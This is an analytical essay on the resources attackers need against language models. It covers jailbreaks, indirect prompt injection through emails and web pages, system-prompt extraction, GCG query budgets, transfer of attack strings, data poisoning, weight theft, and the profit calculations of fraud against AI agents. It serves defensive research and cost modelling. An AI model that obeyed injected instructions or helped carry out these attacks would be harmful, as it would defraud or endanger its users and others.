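# Realistic attacker cost assumptions in language model security research

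## What an attacker needs: access, knowledge, money and time

Large language models are programs that learn from vast quantities of text to produce text. Companies sell access to them for writing, programming and customer service, and increasingly let them act for users by reading email, opening files and browsing the web. Some people try to misuse these systems or turn them against their users. Security researchers look for such attacks before criminals find them, and test measures to stop them. In every test, the researchers make assumptions about the attacker's resources. In one experiment the attacker might have a copy of the model and a cluster of processors, and in another only a chat window and a few dozen messages. Researchers may report that the attack works in both cases, but very different people could carry out each one.

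### The vocabulary of attacks

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and what they can spend. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a standard guide to testing defences. They insist on a threat model because nobody can properly check a claim of robustness without one. Either no experiment could refute the claim, or a trivial one would, since an attacker with no limits could alter the model's memory.

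A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), formally describes an attacker who takes a harmful request *P* that the model would refuse, rewrites it as *T*(*P*), and sends *T*(*P*). A human or automatic judge then compares the answer with the original *P*, because the rewriting may have disguised what the attacker wanted. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker has to discover it only once.

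The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it reads the text for someone else. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. In direct prompt injection, which overlaps with jailbreaking, the user types the overriding instructions.

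Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. For example, some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their contents. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or abilities by querying it.

White-box attackers have the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output, so they can compute exactly how a small change to the input would change the output. Black-box attackers see only inputs and outputs. Some attackers have intermediate access and can see, for example, the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

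Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the attack works. Counting by attempts or by requests can give very different rates for the same attack, since ten tries at one request may count as ten attempts or as one request. Xu and colleagues add that an attack with a high rate may fail to reproduce from one run to the next. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted against the particular defence it faces, rather than taken unchanged from an earlier paper.

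### The attacker's bill

Everything an attack consumes makes up the attacker's budget, and money is only one part of it.

NIST lists four kinds of access that matter for language models: the ability to query the model, to edit material it will read, to alter its training data, and to modify the model itself. Their prices vary enormously. Anyone can email a person whose assistant reads the inbox, or download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for others to run and modify. An attacker would have to steal the weights of a closed model. Some of the tools for doing so are cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device, though somebody still has to get it plugged in.

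Knowledge of the target is often easier to get than its owners hope. Companies steer their products with a system prompt, hidden instructions placed before the conversation. *Just Ask* (2026) studies an attacker who tries to recover those instructions by questioning the model. The attacker knows only that a language model sits behind a chat interface, and has to work within rate limits and costs. In earlier work that NIST reviews, a small fixed set of questions extracted more than 60 per cent of such prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

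Computation and queries are partly interchangeable. GCG, a well-known automated attack, searches for a short string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens (word fragments). Those queries take only processor time on the attacker's own copy of a model, but on a commercial service each would be a paid request that the provider can log, slow down or refuse. An attacker can sometimes avoid most of those paid requests by finding the string on an open-weight model and trying it on a closed one, because such strings can transfer between models.

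Skilled labour is harder to see in published results, because a success rate doesn't show how many hours people spent on the attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, a defence that marks trusted text so that the model will attend to it. The researchers judge that people are still the best source of attacks tailored to a defence, but that large-scale human testing is expensive and skill varies.

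Attackers also risk being detected. Suppose a provider closes an account after 50 suspicious messages and a replacement costs $5. An attack that needs 5,000 messages would use up 100 accounts, adding $500 to the attacker's other costs. Detection can also lead to much worse than a lost account. NIST recounts the case of a New Jersey man who got past a face recognition service but was still caught. According to federal prosecutors, he wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

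Finally, an attacker needs resources to profit from a successful attack. A thief who steals a model's weights needs computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. Stolen research ideas are less immediately useful. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that a training recipe has value only for someone with the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them could sell it to a better-equipped buyer. Even in a smaller attack, a fraudster who uses hidden instructions to extract a stranger's bank details still has to move the money.

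### Who the attackers are

Security practitioners have drawn up lists of attacker types for decades. Shostack's *Threat Modeling* (2014) reprints several, including one that Microsoft staff built from FBI data on computer attacks. That list sorts attackers by motive (curiosity, fame, personal gain, national interest) and by skill, from people who can only run other people's tools to specialists with advanced training and funding.

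Most attackers of language models fall into six types. A curious user wants to see what the model will say, and has an evening and a free account. A lone actor has a purpose, perhaps fraud or violence, but little help. A crime group wants income and can divide the work. A company may want to copy a rival's model, and may do so as an ordinary paying customer. An insider has little money but already has the access that others would have to buy. A state has money, staff, legal cover and time.

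Such portraits tend to start arguments about resources. Shostack asks, for example, what happens if the terrorist has a government laboratory supporting him. RAND avoided some of these arguments by classifying operations instead of people, using five "operational capacity" categories with stated limits.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
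| OC1 | One, with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but much access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
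| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, help from a state | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The scale is still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted its definitions unchanged in July 2026, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a security standard aimed at the scale's top category.

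By its makers' own account, it reduces funding, expertise, staff and prior access to one dimension, and it poorly fits an insider, who has access but little else. The budgets can also mislead about states. A state that has already built its tools and trained its people pays far less for one more attack than the full cost of developing it, so a $500,000 technique may deter a gang but mean little to an intelligence agency. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy proposal, expects AI models to strengthen adversaries with few resources, in which case $1,000 will buy more than it did in 2024.

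A more basic problem is that RAND designed the categories for theft of model weights. Its 2024 report leaves out data poisoning, misuse through a legitimate account, and any prompt injection that does not lead to running code. Someone looking for a jailbreak may need only patience and skill with language, not training in information security. The categories are still useful as a common scale of money, people and time, but they do not establish who can get past a chatbot's safeguards.

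### Why researchers assume strong attackers

Much research assumes an attacker who knows everything and has unlimited computing power, although few people have the resources in the lower rows of that table. This practice comes from cryptography, and there are good reasons for it.

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. In the modern version, which Petitcolas gives in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, security must rest on the choice of keys alone, and everything else should be treated as public knowledge. A design shared by many people eventually leaks, and it takes longer to replace than a key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying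 the system.

Neither a system prompt nor a model's weights meet both conditions for a good cryptographic key. A system prompt is easy to replace, but attackers can extract it. Weights are hard to extract in full through queries, but replacing them means training a new model, and RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. This does not mean that every attacker has the weights. Kerckhoffs's principle is a strong reason to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a weaker reason to assume white-box access to a closed model, and no reason to assume any particular computing budget. Kerckhoffs's first rule required only that a cipher be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically, and he thought battlefield messages mattered for a few hours.

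A second reason is that attacks improve, often within months of a defence's publication. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks tuned to each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Against Spotlighting and a similar defence, the stock attacks in a standard test suite succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an adaptive automated search succeeded over 95 per cent of the time. The low figures reflected the weakness of the attacks, so anyone who had deployed those defences because of them would have been relying on attackers not to use better methods.

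The third reason is that an attacker with a larger budget and at least the same access can do everything an attacker with a smaller budget can. If no attack costing up to *B* succeeds, the designer can therefore make a guarantee that covers every weaker attacker too. Random testing cannot support such a guarantee. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the fault, whereas an adversary searches for it deliberately.

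In practice, the promise depends on how thoroughly researchers search for attacks. No experiment tries every attack, and some defences have blocked white-box methods only by disrupting the calculations those methods rely on, while a black-box attacker with enough queries still got through. White-box testing is also convenient. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) observes that it spread because researchers publish their models and defences openly, which gives other researchers access that a real attacker on a closed service would lack.

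### Two questions that one experiment seldom answers

Worst-case testing is meant to establish whether anyone can break a defence, and the tests' designers generally admit that it doesn't show whether anyone will break it this way. Nasr and colleagues state that they aim to study only whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break, so they grant their attackers ample computing power. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential attack on defences for image classifiers, goes further and states that robustness has not increased if an attack takes one second against one defence and ten against another.

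That is surely right for attacks that take seconds, but it is less clear whether the argument holds for much longer ones. Nasr and colleagues accept defences whose security rests on computation beyond anyone's means, and reject any that a cluster of graphics processors can defeat in 24 hours. A spy with one valuable target could easily afford a day of computing, but a fraudster who needs a new attack for each of ten thousand victims, and earns a few dollars from each, would lose money.

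A defence that survives a strong attacker should survive a weak one, but an experiment in which a strong attacker breaks it does not show whether a weak one could. Carlini and colleagues describe two ways of scoring robustness that come close to this distinction. One fixes how far the attacker may alter an image and measures the worst damage, and the other measures the smallest alteration that causes an error. If we replace alteration with cost, the first tests whether an attack exists within a given budget, and the second measures the price of the cheapest attack. Results of the first kind are far easier to produce, because one successful attack is enough. The second requires a search through all the cheap methods, including the crude ones that researchers have little reason to write up.

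An attack's price alone does not determine whether people will use it. Carlini and colleagues note that the often-repeated scenario of fooling a self-driving car with an altered road sign may have little bearing on real adversaries, who have little financial motive for it. In face recognition, attackers have reportedly used different methods from one that researchers demonstrated. The researchers showed that printed eyeglass frames, with a pattern computed to mislead the software, could let the wearer evade recognition or pass for someone else. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many of them aimed at unemployment benefits. According to NIST, the people behind these attempts used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people.

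## What security economics predicts about which attacks are used

Most internet users ignore much of the security advice they receive, yet most get through the year without serious harm. Economists who study security explain this by treating crime as a business. People who make a living from crime stop using attacks that lose money, even if those attacks work.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Herley points out that the traditional picture of attacks cannot describe every user's situation. In that picture, one attacker tries every available method against one user until something works, so the user has to block them all. But the internet had about two billion users when Herley wrote, and even two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, would be outnumbered a thousand to one. The traditional picture also gives defenders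 no way to choose between measures, since it implies that a user who closes nine gaps out of ten is no safer than one who closes none.

### The profit condition

According to Herley, people who attack for money can keep going only if

*E*{*G*} − *C* > 0

where *E*{*G*} is the average gain from an attack and *C* is its cost. The average covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and each success brings in *V*, the average gain is *pV*, so the attacker needs *p* to exceed *C*/*V*. A fraudster who spends $10 on each attempt and clears $200 from each success has to succeed more than once in 20 attempts. Call this minimum success rate *T*.

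The cost of an attack includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, which experiments usually leave out. A stolen bank password is worth much less than the account's balance, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them. The thief needs a "money mule", someone who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route. Each mule lasts for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked computers in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each.

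Those prices are old, and the ways of making money have changed. Herley mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, only as a possible strategy. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most popular ways to profit from a hacked machine. The profit condition still applies, but a defender who relied on Herley's list of unprofitable crimes would have missed ransomware.

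Herley argues against treating the cost of online crime as negligible. If any attack were free, criminals would use it on everyone, continuously. Spam would then overwhelm all other traffic, so anyone who assumes attacks are free has to explain why there is so little spam.

### Attacks that scale

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the total cost:

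*C*(2*N*) ≪ 2*C*(*N*)

Suppose a spammer pays $10,000 for servers and software and a hundredth of a cent for each message. Five million messages cost $10,500, and ten million cost $11,000. If each message also required $1 of research on the recipient, the totals would be about $5 million and $10 million.

A scalable attack that reaches millions of people is easy to notice, so it attracts both defenders and competitors. Most types of attack are not scalable, because any step that needs human effort for each victim makes the total cost grow with the number of victims. Herley classes carefully researched phishing emails as non-scalable, although they succeed more often than generic ones. His earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, adds that attackers who work on victims one at a time reach far fewer people, so they need victims worth much more than average and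 must be able to identify them. Most people therefore never face most of the attacks that would work on them. This could change if language models take over the research on victims, as Carlini and colleagues expect.

Some attacks on AI systems already scale in Herley's sense. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studies false news items that cause AI trading agents to buy or sell. An item costs less than a cent to generate, and reaching more agents on the same feed costs nothing extra. In a simulation on past market data, one item triggered about $16,000 of trades per agent. By the paper's estimate, an attacker could earn only about $10 per agent by trading ahead of those orders. An attacker would therefore need many agents on the same feed to earn much, and the simulation did not test whether anyone could collect the money.

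### Finding the few worth attacking

Attackers who cannot afford to attack everyone have to choose. Call a target viable if the attack would work and would bring in enough to be worthwhile, and let *d* be the fraction of the population that is viable. Attackers cannot see viability directly. They see signs of it, such as a job title or a postcode. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a person who shows sign *s* is viable is

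P(viable | *s*) = *d* · P(*s* | viable) / [*d* · P(*s* | viable) + (1 − *d*) · P(*s* | non-viable)]

When this probability and *d* are both small, it is roughly *d* multiplied by the ratio of P(*s* | viable) to P(*s* | non-viable). The attacker needs it to be at least *T*, which gives

P(*s* | viable) / P(*s* | non-viable) ≥ *T*/*d*

In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20 to break even. *T*/*d* is then (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500, so the sign has to be about 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest (526 without the approximation). In a population of a million, 100 people would be viable. If half of them showed the sign, and one in a thousand of everyone else did, the attacker would have a list of about 1,050 people, 50 of them viable. That is one in 21, slightly below the one in 20 the attacker needs.

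Reliable signs that a target is viable are hard to find. Herley compares them with medical tests, which doctors have refined over decades using millions of known cases. Mammograms flag people who have cancer about 14.5 times as often as people who do not. An attacker who had an equally good sign and needed one success in 20 attacks to break even would lose money unless at least one in about 280 potential targets was viable. Attackers start without such records and can learn what viable victims look like only by finding some.

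Attackers can always target only the people who show the strongest signs of being viable, but then they miss most of the viable targets. When one person in 100,000 is viable and one attack in ten must succeed, the sample classifier in Herley's paper picks out fewer than 1 per cent of the viable targets. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the magazine version of the paper, points out that when density falls tenfold, the attacker's gains therefore generally fall more than tenfold. Herley suggests that banks could use this by creating phantom accounts that look worth attacking but only waste a thief's time.

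The same calculation applies to the users of an AI agent. In this example with invented figures, a million people use an agent that reads their email and can make payments. A hidden instruction in an email could trigger a payment for 200 of them, or one in 5,000, because they have switched off the confirmation step and keep money in the linked account. The criminal keeps $400 from each successful attack after paying the money mules.

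The criminal could write a convincing message for each person, using $10 of labour per message. *T* is then 10/400, or 1/40, and *T*/*d* is 125. The best available sign of a viable user is a public post about using the agent, which 30 per cent of viable users and 1 per cent of the others have made. That ratio is 30, well below 125. Writing to all 10,058 people who show the sign would cost about $100,600 and bring in $24,000, even if the message worked on every viable user among them.

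Alternatively, the criminal could send one crude message to all one million users, for $2,000 in set-up costs and a tenth of a cent per message. It would work on only 20 of the 200 viable users, but it would bring in $8,000 for a total cost of $3,000. In an experiment that measured success rates, the tailored message would appear ten times as effective, yet only the crude one makes money. The agent's provider could also stop the crude attack without making the model harder to fool. If a filter recognised the repeated message after 10,000 copies, the criminal would have spent $2,010 to earn, on average, $80.

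### Weakest links, total effort and weakest targets

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that attackers who go after a whole population face a sum-of-effort defence, in which the return depends on how well all the users together resist the attack. For these attackers, the paper rejects the common saying among security engineers that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. Its example is a bank customer whose dog's name would open the account. Suppose discovering a dog's name costs $1, one customer in a thousand is exposed in this way, and each exposed account yields $500. Researching a million customers would cost $1 million and bring in only $500,000 from the thousand exposed accounts.

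The weakest link still matters when an attacker targets a specific customer. A jealous former partner, for example, may already know the name of the customer's dog and does not need to profit from the attack.

*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) models attackers who will settle for any victim with a "weakest-target" game, which the researchers developed further in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*. Each player decides how much to spend on protection, and the attacker compromises whoever is least protected and leaves everyone else alone. A spammer who wants hijacked computers and does not care whose they are might behave this way. In the researchers' weakest-link game, by contrast, the lowest level of protection sets the risk for everybody, as when one employee's weak password lets an intruder into a whole company's network.

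The simplest weakest-target game has no equilibrium in which every player settles on a fixed level of protection. This is because nobody gains by spending much more than the least protected player, but that player always gains by spending slightly more than the others. If enough protection can defeat the attack completely, and protection costs no more than self-insurance such as backups, the only equilibrium in fixed choices is for everyone to protect themselves fully.

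Companies that offer language models are in a similar position with some attackers. Someone who wants a phishing email written has little reason to struggle with a well-guarded model if another will write it. The analogy fails because the loss in the game falls on the player with the weakest protection, while a phishing email harms the person who receives it. A company that drives a fraudster to a competitor prevents the misuse of its own model, but it helps the victim only if the competitor's model is worse at the job or costs more to use.

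### The work-averse attacker

Attackers also have to decide when to develop a new method. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from the fact that writing a reliable exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw, requires a lot of skilled work up front. Running an existing exploit costs very little. Its revenue declines as users install patches: if a fraction *θ* of *N* machines has the flaw, and *λ* is the rate of patching, *Nθe*^(−*λt*) machines remain vulnerable after time *t*. The attacker does best to carry on with the old exploit until the decline justifies the fixed cost of a new one. The model gives the length of that wait, *W*, as

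*W* = (1/*δ*) · log[ *K*/*r* − (*δ*/(*λ* + *δ*)) · Δ*θ* · *N* ]

Here *K* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* the revenue per machine, *δ* the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and Δ*θ* the additional fraction of machines that the new exploit would reach. The attacker waits longer if the exploit is more expensive and less time if it would reach more new victims. If *K* is zero, the attacker has no reason to wait, so the all-powerful attacker of traditional security is a special case of the model.

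Security economics predicts that mass attackers will rarely use a second exploit for the same version of a program, because it reaches no new machines. It also predicts that they will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and will go more than 100 days between new exploits.

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records that the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million computers, over periods of up to three years. Their regressions use 2,324,500 observations, each describing two successive attacks. In all four kinds of software they examined, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. Among browser plug-ins and similar add-ons, attacks on a different version were the next most common, and attacks on a second flaw in the same version were the rarest, as the model predicts. For servers, the difference in frequency between those two kinds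 of attack was too small to be sure of.

Internet Explorer was an exception to the prediction because of a single pair of flaws. The exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so it took almost no effort to write. When the researchers removed the pair, the predicted order returned. This explanation fits the theory well, but they found it only after seeing the exception.

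The attackers were also slow to adopt new exploits. A second attack was more likely to reuse the old flaw than to use a new one until about 800 days had passed, and about 20 per cent of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. With controls for the type and location of the user, each additional year between attacks was associated with about 9 per cent fewer machines attacked. The number was about 37 per cent lower when the second flaw was easy to exploit, which the researchers attribute to cheap exploits needing fewer victims to recover their cost. This regression accounts for only 13 per cent of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

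The records contain no direct information about anyone's costs or income, and new exploits could also appear slowly because only a few people can write good ones or because the parts of an attack are hard to buy. Allodi and colleagues doubt that skilled exploit writers are so scarce, because many sellers compete in underground markets. The data come from one company's customers and date from 2013 or earlier.

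A universal jailbreak has much the same cost structure as an exploit. If jailbreak users are as work-averse as exploit users, most will copy a published jailbreak and look for another only when the provider blocks it. This is still a prediction for language models. It suggests that blocking published jailbreaks quickly would stop many casual users but do little to stop groups that can develop their own.

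### Where the profit condition stops applying

These results all concern attackers who target many people for gain. Allodi and colleagues explicitly exclude specialist groups that choose a few valuable targets and can build an attack for each. Carlini and colleagues use a similar profit calculation in their 2025 paper and exclude state attackers.

Herley says his argument fails if the gain is infinite or the cost is zero, because the profit condition then rules nothing out and the defender has to block every attack again. He thinks neither can happen in financial crime. But losing money on an attack would not deter a terrorist who values mass killing above anything else money could buy, or a state that wants one particular secret, so both come close to the case of infinite gain.

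These attackers still have to be able to pay for an attack, so the condition *E*{*G*} > *C* is replaced by *C* ≤ *B*, where *B* is their budget. Someone with $5,000 cannot carry out a $100,000 attack. The traditional model therefore applies again only in part. Defenders have to block every attack that these people could afford, including many that would make no business sense, but they can leave out attacks that nobody could afford.

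Other protections that Herley describes also disappear. The scarcity of viable victims no longer helps, because someone who wants dangerous instructions from a public chatbot does not have to search for a victim. The average return does not matter either, since one success may be enough. If a thousand people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent.

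Waiting to see which attacks people use becomes much riskier too. *The Iterated Weakest Link* suggests that when a defender does not know which of several threats is the cheapest to carry out, letting some attacks succeed may be more rational than over-investing in defence. That may be good advice for payment fraud, where a bank can absorb a loss and then fix the gap, but it would be terrible advice for a pandemic.

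Layers of defence can still work against large numbers of determined attackers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models a target with *n* defences, each of which an attack gets past with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attacks gets past them all is 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*. Ten defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time keep the risk from five attacks to about 0.1 per cent. By the same formula, about 17 more defences would keep the risk that low against five million attacks. This assumes that the defences fail independently. If one jailbreak gets past both a model's refusal training and the filter that checks its output, the two layers give little more protection than one.

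Lohn also considers attackers who learn from each failure and never have to defeat the same defence twice. Extra layers then help mainly by giving the defender more chances to catch them. If there are 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and every attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through is less than 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that the defender repairs everything after catching someone. It also assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, which is untrue of people who post jailbreaks online.

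### One model, two kinds of attacker

Fraudsters and would-be mass killers use a general-purpose language model through the same interface. A new filter that adds $5 to the cost of each harmful answer would end a scam that earns $2 per victim and needs a new answer for each one, but it would make no difference to someone prepared to spend $10,000 on a weapon. A jailbreak that takes an expert two weeks to find has most of its cost up front instead. It is a poor investment for most small-time fraudsters, but a single attacker in RAND's second category could manage it.

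A developer therefore needs to measure fraud and catastrophic misuse differently. For fraud, it needs to compare the cost per victim, including the cost of collecting the money, with the average return. Partial defences are valuable because each one removes some of the profit. For catastrophic misuse, it needs to compare the price of the cheapest route to one success with the budgets of the people who might want that success. Raising the price from $50 to $100 would achieve very little, since nearly everyone who could pay $50 could also pay $100.

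Researchers also have to distinguish the cost of discovering an attack from the cost of reusing it. A well-funded group might spend $50,000 finding a universal jailbreak that later appears on a public forum. From then until the provider blocks it, a terrorist with $500 needs only the money and skill to copy it.

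## Audits of published attacks and surveys of practitioners

If attackers avoid expensive methods while cheaper ones are profitable, many attacks in research papers should be rare in practice. Two studies from before 2025 examined this by comparing papers with what happens in the field. They are partly out of date because they mostly cover older machine-learning systems, such as image classifiers and phishing detectors.

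Much of the research they examine is about evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers with white-box access often compute it from the model's gradients, which measure the effect of each small change to the input.

### Simple tactics against working detectors

In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched for such attacks in the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. In slides about the work, Apruzzese (2023) says the team found no evidence that adversarial examples had caused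 any real incident.

The team then obtained records from a security company's phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about half of them, until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had changed the style of the brand's name on 25 of these pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none requires computing a gradient. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot be certain how anyone made a particular page, since a computed change can look like one made by guesswork.

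A more serious limitation is that the study drew its pages from the cases the detector was uncertain about. A page that fooled the detector completely, as a well-computed attack aims to do, would have received a confident score and been left out. The study is good evidence that simple tricks were common among partly successful attacks, but it provides little evidence about the attacks that succeeded completely.

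Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's defences against spam, which have four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike a normal user's. Only the fourth examines the content, with the kind of model that research papers usually attack. Blocked spammers typically cannot tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. This makes it hard to use attacks that need thousands of quick queries with clear answers. A chatbot provider that combines account checks, filters and refusal training creates some of the same difficulties. However, chatbot users see the model's reply, so they get much better feedback than spammers.

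The third case is a 2021 contest in which entrants modified ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams achieved perfect scores, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used 97 per cent fewer queries than the fourth-placed team, but query counts leave out labour and expertise. The winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who relied on deep knowledge of web pages and finished on the 42nd and last day. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team had probably automated its queries, with little human effort. The winners spent some of their 42 days waiting to see how their rivals did, so the dates exaggerate the difference in labour. Even so, an attacker who had to pay for specialists might have found the 9,982-query attack cheapest.

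The researchers also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63 per cent ran their experiments on images, and only 5 per cent considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five experimented on a real system. Fifty-seven per cent tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence, but they often left out human time and expertise. Twenty-seven per cent did not mention economics at all.

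The papers used inconsistent labels for what attackers know. One paper's "grey-box" attacker had roughly the same knowledge as another's "white-box" attacker, so a reader cannot compare results by these labels alone. Apruzzese and colleagues consider each paper legitimate by itself, but they criticize the field as a whole for neglecting the systems that criminals most often try to get past.

The study's main conclusion, that real attackers use simple tactics, is still influential. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites the study to support the claim that there is no evidence of real intruders using gradients, although the study's evidence was more than three years old by then.

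### What 271 practitioners let outsiders do

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). They asked whether outsiders could access each system's training data, weights, inputs and outputs, and compared the answers with the access that the six most studied attacks require. The table divides evasion into white-box and black-box forms.

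| Attack | Purpose | What an outsider must reach | Share of respondents who allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Make the model perform badly | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Teach the model to react to a hidden trigger | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Cause a wrong answer | Weights and inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Cause a wrong answer | Inputs, usually outputs | 34.6% |
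| Model extraction | Copy the model | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Learn whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Learn general properties of the training data | Weights | 4.8% |

Every attack was therefore possible against some real systems. The shares may be slightly low, because the totals include people who skipped questions.

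Research often overestimated how much data an attacker could control. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data. Most survey respondents did not give outsiders access to their training data, but an attacker might still tamper with public sources that their companies used. About 30 per cent of respondents took no data from public sources, and another 20 per cent took less than a tenth of their data from them. Even those who took more were not necessarily exposed to the attacks in the papers, since an attacker is unlikely to control every public source a company uses.

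Respondents tended to allow either few or no queries or an unlimited number. About 37 per cent allowed none, 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and 16 per cent set no limit. Only 5 per cent set a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that attacks in 8 of 11 black-box evasion papers needed.

This comparison makes the mismatch look larger than it is, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. The survey's figures add up to about 24 per cent of respondents allowing at least 1,000 queries and 29 per cent allowing at least 100. Cutting an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 would therefore let it reach few additional systems. An attack that needed only a handful of queries could reach about 44 per cent. Grosse and colleagues also warn against relying on query limits for security, because a company can easily change them.

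These percentages do not apply directly to language models. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Each respondent also described one project, so a chatbot with millions of users would count the same as an internal tool with ten. Only 4 per cent of respondents allowed what white-box evasion requires, but anyone can query a public chatbot or have white-box access to an open-weight model.

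Forty-eight per cent of respondents took someone else's model and trained it further on their own data, a finding that probably does carry over. An attacker who had tampered with the original model would not need access to those companies' data.

### The case against preparing for unlikely attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued in 2025 that most businesses should not pay for models specially trained to resist attacks. Such "robust" models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, a fraction *p* of its inputs are attacks, and robust training lowers accuracy by *z*. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile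 only when

*z* < *pA*

If the non-robust model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model would have to be more than 94.05 per cent accurate. This leaves out training, which can require 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation.

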